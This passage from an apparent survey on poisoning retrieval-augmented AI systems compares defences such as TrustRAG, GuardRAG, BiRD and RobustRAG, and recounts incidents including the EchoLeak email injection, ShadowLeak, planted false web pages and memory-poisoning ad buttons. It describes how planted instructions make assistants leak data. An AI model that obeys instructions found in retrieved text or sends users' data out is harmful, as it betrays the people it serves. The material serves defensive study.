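Larkfield should also record where each document came from, including the account that submitted it, the time it arrived and any later edits. Those records have to come from the shop's own systems, because a reviewer can put any date or endorsement in the text of a review, and both CorruptRAG and AuthChain exploit this. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) doesn't treat timestamps or search rankings as reliable evidence, because attackers can manipulate them. That makes sense for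 web pages, whose owners can date them as they like, but a shop's internal log of who saved a page is much harder to fake.

Restricting who can add or edit documents takes little effort and doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it is the best place for a shop to start. It gives much less protection to a system that searches the web or imports documents from suppliers. Zhurekbay and colleagues assume that a defender can't control every addition to the collection. Someone with a stolen staff password could also edit the returns policy. The other defences are for poisoned documents that get in anyway.

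### Filtering what the retriever returns

PoisonedRAG's five texts for a question all support the same false answer, and the same language model wrote them, so their embeddings tend to be close together. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to find them. It sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by their embeddings and discards a group whose documents are suspiciously similar. Before discarding a group, it checks how many words the documents share, to avoid throwing out genuine documents grouped with a single planted one. In a second stage, the system's own language model compares the remaining documents with what it learned in training.

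On Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, one planted text succeeded 73% of the time without a defence, 50% with the grouping stage alone and 9% with both stages. At the highest level of poisoning tested, the rates were 98%, 6% and 2%. Grouping therefore works well against several planted texts, but most of the reduction for a single text comes from the second stage. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also combines grouping with a check for conflicts.

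Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, use only the embeddings, with no extra calls to a language model. GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-copies and groups the rest. It gives each group a suspicion score:

S = cos(q, μ) × log(n + 1) × 1/(σ + ε)

- cos(q, μ) is the similarity between the question and the centre of the group.
- n is the number of documents in the group.
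- σ is their average distance from the centre.
- ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose three planted reviews have a similarity of 0.9 to the question and an average distance of 0.2 from their centre. Their score is about 0.9 × 1.39 × 5 = 6.2. Three genuine delivery pages with a similarity of 0.6 and an average distance of 0.5 score about 1.7. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score if that group has at least three documents.

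With five planted texts per question, GuardRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Llama-2-13B from 77–87% to 2–8%. An attacker who could test texts against GuardRAG and pick five that were less alike succeeded 23% of the time.

The score doesn't measure whether a document is true, so honest documents that agree can look like an attack. When Jiao and colleagues filled the results with honest passages that paraphrased each other, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. For Larkfield, stating the returns deadline on forty product pages makes it harder for a few planted reviews to outnumber the correct statements, but it also creates the kind of group that GuardRAG removes.

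Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BiRD*, look at rankings instead. BiRD uses each retrieved document as a new search query and compares the resulting list with the original one. The comparison covers the n documents that appear in both lists:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a document's positions in the two lists. If four documents appear in both lists and only the top two have swapped places, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. If the order is completely reversed, Σ d² is 20 and ρ is −1. Planted documents tend to produce lists much like the original, because they resemble both the question and each other. BiRD combines ρ with each document's similarity to the question to decide which documents to remove.

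Gao and colleagues report that the BiRD defence lowered the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate by up to 54% and added less than a second per question on average. The pattern BiRD relies on was observed in small test collections, with 20 legitimate documents and five planted ones per question. A legitimate page that answers the question very directly might produce the same pattern.

A filter can also look for a single document that stands out, but this fails when the attacker plants several. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector that looks for unusual gaps in the retrieval scores. With one planted text per HotpotQA question, it caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer. With five, it caught none of 96, because planted texts filled all five places in the retrieved results and left no legitimate text for comparison.

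### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang and colleagues introduced RobustRAG, which leaves planted texts among the retrieved passages but limits how much each can affect the final answer. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the software combines the answers.

Suppose Larkfield's retriever returns ten passages. Three planted reviews give a deadline of 90 days, five legitimate pages give the correct 30 days, and two legitimate pages don't mention a deadline, so the model answers "I don't know" for those. The correct answer wins by five votes to three. In an ordinary prompt, one review calling the other pages outdated could change the answer, but here it can change only one vote. If the retriever returns five passages and all five are planted, the false answer wins 5–0, and no voting rule can recover the correct answer because none of the passages supports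 it.

RobustRAG can also guarantee some results in advance. Let k be the number of passages and k′ the most that an attacker can plant among them. Count the votes from the k − k′ honest passages that are sure to remain, and let v₁ be the votes for the leading answer and v₂ the votes for the runner-up. The attacker can't change the result if

v₁ − v₂ > k′

because even k′ extra votes for the runner-up would leave it behind. In the example, 5 − 0 is greater than 3, so no three planted texts could win, whatever they contained.

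Now suppose the two other honest passages give an old deadline of 14 days. The correct answer still wins with five votes, against three for the planted reviews' 90 days and two for 14 days. But it leads the old deadline by only three votes, so the attacker could have forced a 5–5 tie by planting 14 days instead of 90. Winning this vote therefore doesn't guarantee that the correct answer would win whatever the attacker planted.

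For answers that aren't multiple choice, Xiang and colleagues define the guarantee as

τ = min M(r, a), over all r in R

where R is the set of answers the system could give with up to k′ planted passages, a is the right answer, and M is 1 if r contains a and 0 if it doesn't. If τ is 1, the system answers correctly whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. But the guarantee covers only k′ planted passages. If k′ is 3 and a fourth gets in, it no longer applies.

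Counting votes is also harder when the model writes freely, since "30 days" and "a month" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG counts the keywords in each answer, keeps the common ones and has the model answer again from those keywords alone. Its settings for short questions keep any keyword that appears in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of passages that gave an answer. In Larkfield's vote n is 8, so a keyword needs to appear in two answers. Both "30" and "90" would be kept, and the model would have to choose between them, whereas a plain vote would have decided the answer.

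On the RealtimeQA question set, with Mistral-7B and at most one of ten passages planted, the keyword version guaranteed correct answers to 38% of questions. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for the undefended system. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 80% to 15%, so it often worked on questions where it couldn't guarantee a correct answer. When five of the ten passages were planted, it couldn't guarantee correct answers to any questions.

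Calculating τ requires the right answer and a set of passages known to be unpoisoned. Researchers can calculate it for test questions, but Larkfield couldn't use it to check whether the answer a customer just received was safe.

### Checking passages against the model's own knowledge

If planted texts dominate the results, the model's memory may be the only source with the right answer. *Astute RAG* (2024) uses that memory as another source. As *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes the method, the model first writes passages from memory without seeing any documents. It combines these with the retrieved passages, labels each by source, groups those that agree and drops unreliable ones. It then answers from each group and picks the answer that seems most reliable, based on factors such as source, agreement and its own confidence.

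TrustRAG's second stage works similarly, which helps explain why TrustRAG with Llama-3.1-8B still answered 83% of questions correctly at the highest level of poisoning on Natural Questions. The same model answered 70% correctly without any documents, so it could produce most of the answers from its training alone.

Larkfield can't expect the same benefit, because models haven't learned its returns deadline. A model that generates a typical deadline based on other shops could count that guess as evidence against Larkfield's real policy.

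### Five defences against one planted text

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested TrustRAG, RobustRAG, AstuteRAG and two simpler defences, Paraphrase and InstructRAG. Paraphrase rewrites the question before retrieval so that it matches the planted text less closely. InstructRAG prompts the model to examine the documents critically. The table gives attack success rates with one planted text per question, averaged over six models and three question sets.

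| Defence | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| Paraphrase | 49% | 64% | 73% | 71% | 67% |
| InstructRAG | 30% | 40% | 30% | 42% | 47% |
| TrustRAG | 50% | 44% | 64% | 61% | 44% |
| RobustRAG | 19% | 19% | 19% | 20% | 18% |
| AstuteRAG | 31% | 40% | 26% | 39% | 47% |

RobustRAG did about equally well against every attack, as one would expect from voting, since a planted text gets one vote however persuasive it is. The other defences depend on the model's judgement, and their effectiveness varied greatly between models, which the averages don't show. AstuteRAG held DenialRAG's success rate to 8% on GPT-5.2, but the attack still succeeded 75–86% of the time on Mistral-7B. InstructRAG also barely affected DenialRAG on Mistral-7B, though it cut the success rate on GPT-5-mini from 67–79% to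 18–24%.

Those tests didn't measure what the defences cost when nobody is attacking. Zhou and colleagues did so for every defence in the table except Paraphrase. These are the shares of questions answered correctly from clean documents, averaged over the same three question sets:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Mistral-Nemo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents at all | 73% | 66% |
| None | 80% | 76% |
| InstructRAG | 82% | 74% |
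| TrustRAG | 86% | 76% |
| RobustRAG | 52% | 61% |
| AstuteRAG | 82% | 77% |

RobustRAG, the strongest defence in the first table, reduced accuracy by far the most in this one. Both models did worse with it than with no documents, partly because many HotpotQA questions need facts from several passages and the model never sees those passages together. But accuracy on Natural Questions also fell, from 76% to 45% on GPT-4o. Xiang and colleagues found almost no loss on most of their short-answer tests. They used Google results, where more of the passages may have contained the full answer, and Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

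The two studies also report different slowdowns for RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues found that it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system, while Zhou and colleagues found that it took 11 to 12 times as long. TrustRAG and AstuteRAG took about twice as long.

TrustRAG and AstuteRAG do not appear to reduce accuracy, and TrustRAG improves it on GPT-4o. This is probably because the models could already answer many of the questions without retrieval. On a company's private documents, the same checks could easily reject correct information.

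### What the success rate hides

Counting every mention of the false answer as a success, as Zhurekbay and colleagues did, can be misleading, as Dahal and Xiong show. For each question, they compared four replies from Llama-3-8B: with and without planted texts, and with and without a defence. They used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG's keyword method. The net benefit of a defence is

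N = P − J

where P is the share of questions on which the defence removed the false answer from the reply, and J is the share on which it introduced the false answer.

With one planted text per HotpotQA question, the false answer appeared in 60 of the 100 undefended replies. With TrustRAG, it disappeared from 20 of those replies but appeared in 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only prevented attacks would miss the 20 new false answers and overstate the benefit of TrustRAG. With five planted texts per question, TrustRAG removed the false answer from 65 replies and introduced it in only one.

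Dahal and Xiong then read the 40 replies that had changed in the one-text test. Of the 20 apparent preventions, 16 were real. Only six of the 20 apparent new failures were real wrong answers. In the other 14, TrustRAG's reply mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected it. TrustRAG was therefore more useful than the count suggested.

The attacker's answer can also appear without an attack. With clean documents, it appeared in 17 of the 100 HotpotQA replies without TrustRAG and in 29 with it. Subtracting these rates would make TrustRAG appear to reduce the effect of poisoning from 43 points (60 − 17) to 31 (60 − 29), but the whole reduction would come from its worse results on clean documents.

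Dahal and Xiong also had GPT-4o mini judge whether each reply endorsed the false answer. With one planted text per question, the results out of 100 were:

| Defence | HotpotQA, mentioned | HotpotQA, endorsed | Natural Questions, mentioned | Natural Questions, endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG's keyword method | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
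| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On Natural Questions, the keyword method looks slightly better than TrustRAG if every mention counts, but much worse if only endorsements count. The instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence worsened both measures, although InstructRAG's more elaborate instructions had helped most of the models in the other study.

Counting mentions of the attacker's answer as successes may also explain a large disagreement about TrustRAG. Zhou and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 9%, and Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 47%, both with one PoisonedRAG text per question on Natural Questions and Llama-3.1-8B. TrustRAG's replies are often long, with a median of about 170 words in Dahal and Xiong's clean tests, so they can easily mention an answer and reject it. The two studies may also have set TrustRAG up differently.

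The judge's definite verdicts on endorsement matched those of human reviewers for 64 of 69 replies, but it often gave no definite verdict. When it assessed whether TrustRAG's replies to 200 clean HotpotQA questions were correct, it reached no verdict on 147 of them. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open whether TrustRAG's answers remain useful when there is no attack.

### Tracing a planted text after a wrong answer

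When a customer complains about a wrong answer, Larkfield has to find the text that caused it. Searching the whole collection would be slow and would wrongly flag clean texts. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts from the customer's question. It retrieves the top k texts, identifies and removes any that led to the wrong answer, and repeats the process until no poisoned texts remain in the top k. It has to repeat because removing one planted review can move another into the top k.

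Deleting a whole passage can be wasteful, since a review might contain nine useful sentences about a kettle and one false sentence about the returns deadline. Cui and Liu's RAGCharacter method aims to find the false sentence. The shop has to log each question and reply, along with the exact text in the prompt, the documents it came from and where the software split them. After a complaint, the method hides one suspicious stretch of text at a time and runs the model again. If hiding a sentence removes the false deadline from the reply, that sentence probably caused the error.

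This method works with closed models because it only requires running them again. In Cui and Liu's benchmark, it had the best balance between finding the planted words and not flagging harmless ones. The source is harder to identify when several passages support the same answer. If two reviews give the false deadline, hiding the sentence in one of them may not change the answer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the attacker's answer itself, and can do so before the model replies. They measure the influence of each token in a retrieved document as

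influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

where x is the text, xᵢ is the embedding of its i-th token, y is a fixed phrase that introduces an answer, and the gradient (∇) is taken with respect to xᵢ. A large value means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of the phrase. The method collects influential words that recur across several documents, then repeats the test with each of those words in place of y. If influential words still recur, it raises an alarm. They often include the false answer.

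At its most sensitive settings, this method detected 95% to 99% of poisoned questions on Llama-3.1-8B in about 1.2 seconds each, compared with 92% to 96% in about nine seconds for RAGForensics. With more balanced settings, the method detected 88% across three models and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on a small set of questions where several unpoisoned documents supported the same answer. The method requires access to the model's weights. It is also poorly suited to finding a single planted text, because it looks for words that recur across documents.

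Once Larkfield has found a planted review, the shop can go back to its records of where documents came from and check everything else the same account submitted, including reviews aimed at questions that no customer has asked yet.

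## Incidents in deployed products and combined attacks

Most of the results so far come from systems that researchers built for testing. Commercial assistants have extra filters and access controls, and their developers can fix a weakness quickly, so laboratory success rates may not apply to them. Documented cases in real products include flaws that let an attacker steal data by sending an email, false web pages that journalists and marketers published as tests, propaganda sites whose claims chatbots repeat, and advertising aimed at assistants' memories. The propaganda and advertising come from real campaigns, but the studies of them don't measure how many users were misled.

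### Emails that could make an assistant leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

The email contained instructions for Copilot, disguised as an ordinary business request to the employee. The instructions had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential details in its reply, in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

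Microsoft had three protections against the attack: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed links to outside sites, and a rule limiting which sites the chat window could contact. Aim Security's researchers found a way around each one separately, and each bypass keeps working until someone fixes it. A patient attacker can therefore get past all three more often than the one time in a thousand expected if each independently stopped 90% of attacks.

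They reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so EchoLeak was a demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. Microsoft rated the flaw's potential severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but these scores don't measure how often attacks happen.

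Similar flaws appeared before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed that July. An email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the attack worked only if the user clicked it. ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own network might not have detected it. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, with no known victims.

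All three flaws are indirect prompt injection rather than poisoning with false content, so the attacks did not depend on anyone believing the emails. The flaws confirm that a commercial assistant can retrieve a planted instruction in normal use and follow it, but they provide no success rate to compare with laboratory results.

### False pages that changed AI answers

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested poisoning with false content in 2026. He published an article on his website ranking himself the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, based on a contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact.

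No honest page discussed the subject, which fits the laboratory finding that obscure questions are the easiest targets. A journalist at Business Insider then published a rival claim about a later contest, but the AI tool she tested still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this happened mainly because several sites had mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

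*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes a larger test, run for Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in search results. Makosiewicz invented a paperweight company, built it a website and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it. He then added a page of official denials to the site, planted three false accounts elsewhere and asked the questions again. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in about 37% to 39% of their answers, while the two versions of ChatGPT did so in under 7%. Claude used none of the pages and kept answering that the company didn't exist.

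The most effective planted account was an article presented as an investigation. It corrected obvious falsehoods about the company, then added new ones. DenialRAG and CorruptRAG similarly work by explaining why the competing claim is wrong. But Makosiewicz's article also differed from the other two accounts in site and level of detail, so the test can't show that the corrections made it persuasive.

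Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* objects that 49 of the 56 questions contained an assumption about the company, and that the official page mostly declined to give the requested details. The company also had no history to mark its website as authoritative. These are good reasons not to apply the percentages to a well-known brand, though a new business might be just as exposed. The article goes too far in arguing that the test involved no lies because the company was invented. The three planted accounts contradicted each other, so they couldn't all be true.

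Germain also found companies doing this in earnest. In one case, AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

### Propaganda sites and the audits that disagree about them

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). They concluded that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots.

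Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. They criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each from two countries, and only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. With so few prompts, though, the result depends heavily on which claims they picked.

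Four audits from 2026 used newer models or more questions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on an audit by Demos, a British think tank, that used 50 claims from a fake human rights organization. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR journalists and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covered only Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

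| Audit | What the questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin-linked false claims, some widely debunked and some obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | Claims from one sanctioned organization | 16.6% endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate |
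| NPR | Recent false stories from three countries | About a quarter failed to debunk the story clearly |
| GDI | Contested claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% matched the propaganda |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. GDI deliberately chose subjects that mainstream news hadn't covered, so the models had few accurate pages to retrieve. Greene and Shapiro found that the rate fell further on ordinary questions about Ukraine. This matches the laboratory finding that poisoning is less effective when the collection contains more correct texts.

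The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it named the source and warned that the claim was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. These are about 20% and 34% of all their answers, well below the roughly 70% that repeated a claim. Answers also vary between attempts. When asked eight times whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village, Mistral sometimes said that it had and sometimes that there was no evidence of it.

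Some of the models weren't the ones most people use. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the cause is a "data void", a subject that reliable sources barely cover, rather than manipulation. Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 of the answers they collected, and almost all of those answers were to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. They reason that successful manipulation would have produced links in answers to many kinds of question.

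This is a reasonable argument against the idea that propaganda has contaminated the models' training. It is weaker against retrieval poisoning, because a planted page only has to rank highly for its own question. A successful poisoning campaign would therefore produce links on narrow subjects that few other sites cover, which is what they found. Data voids and deliberate planting can also go together, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void on purpose. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, calls the practice "RAG poisoning" because it works on the live web without touching the model. (Miller co-wrote the Demos report.)

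Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But in this small sample, about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before, possibly because other sites had repeated the same claims.

NPR's test, unusually, compared chatbots with ordinary search. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. After NPR shared the failed queries, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google updated some of its answers. Such fixes apply to individual questions and don't correct the underlying weakness.

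All these cases involve false content, and none of the audits describes pages that give the model instructions. Real propaganda reaches deployed products, but the auditors asked the questions themselves, and Google called NPR's queries "rare". Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to release aggregate data on chatbot use, which would help show how often ordinary users get such answers.

### Advertising written into an assistant's memory

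Many assistants save facts about a user and consult them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reports that companies are trying to plant advertising in this saved memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies, including some in health and finance.

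This is prompt injection, because the company has no authority to instruct the visitor's assistant. But the text arrives labelled as the visitor's own message, so training a model to prioritize users over retrieved documents wouldn't help. Some of the messages also tried to plant biased content by including whole passages of marketing copy. Once saved, an entry like this might influence many later answers without having to outrank other documents each time.

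The report documents attempts rather than successes and gives no success rate. Microsoft found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions on a biased recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft has added protections to Copilot, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Users can also review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognize.

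The findings are limited evidence of how well laboratory attacks work in practice, but they support the assumption that companies would try them. Every company involved was a real business. Free tools made the buttons easy to add, so Larkfield's competitors would need no special skill to try the same thing.

### How the attacks combine

Multi-turn conversation can help attackers extract system prompts as well as jailbreak models. ExtraHerO and the *Just Ask* agent both recover more of a prompt by asking further questions. As with jailbreaks, some of that gain may come from more chances rather than from building on earlier replies. Persistence got almost nothing from the models that had resisted Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' first attempts.

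Li and colleagues found that prompt injections succeeded more often when the attacker already had the extracted system prompt. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 vulnerability in an email assistant. Crafted messages could expose the system prompt and bypass controls on what the assistant was allowed to do, which led to a data leak.

Companies disagree about how serious a leak is. When Yang and colleagues reported leaks on six platforms, Alibaba and Baidu rated them as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four only acknowledged the reports. OpenAI's policy is that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty programme because they aren't separate bugs that someone can fix directly. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak partly because the attack relied on gaps in ordinary software, whereas a model's tendency to repeat its instructions can't be traced to a single line of code.

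The most damaging combination uses a retrieved document to expose other data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* breaks EchoLeak into four parts: an email from an outsider, access to the organization's content, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out. Suppose Larkfield's assistant reads reviews and can look up a customer's order. A planted review could contain an instruction to put the customer's address into a link to an outside site. A rival who had extracted the system prompt would know which tools the assistant had and could write the review to suit them. EchoLeak, as Reddy and Gujral describe it, needed neither a leaked prompt nor a long conversation.

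The chance of such a theft is the product of three probabilities:

P(theft) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed, given retrieved) × P(data gets out, given obeyed)

Tests of planted instructions usually measure only part of such an attack. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted a false answer in the reply as a success, so their success rates don't show whether data could leave the system. A reranker can defeat most planted instructions, so a test without one may overstate the danger to a system that uses one. Ye and colleagues tested attempts to make an agent leak data, and found that success depended heavily on how much the model mistook the planted text for text from a more trusted source.

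Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping text from outsiders apart from internal documents, which lowers the first two probabilities. They accept that this makes an assistant less useful because it may ignore relevant emails. Larkfield can lower the third probability with less loss of usefulness by removing every outside link and image from a reply before the customer's browser loads it. The planted review might still make the assistant include the address in its reply, but only the customer would see it.
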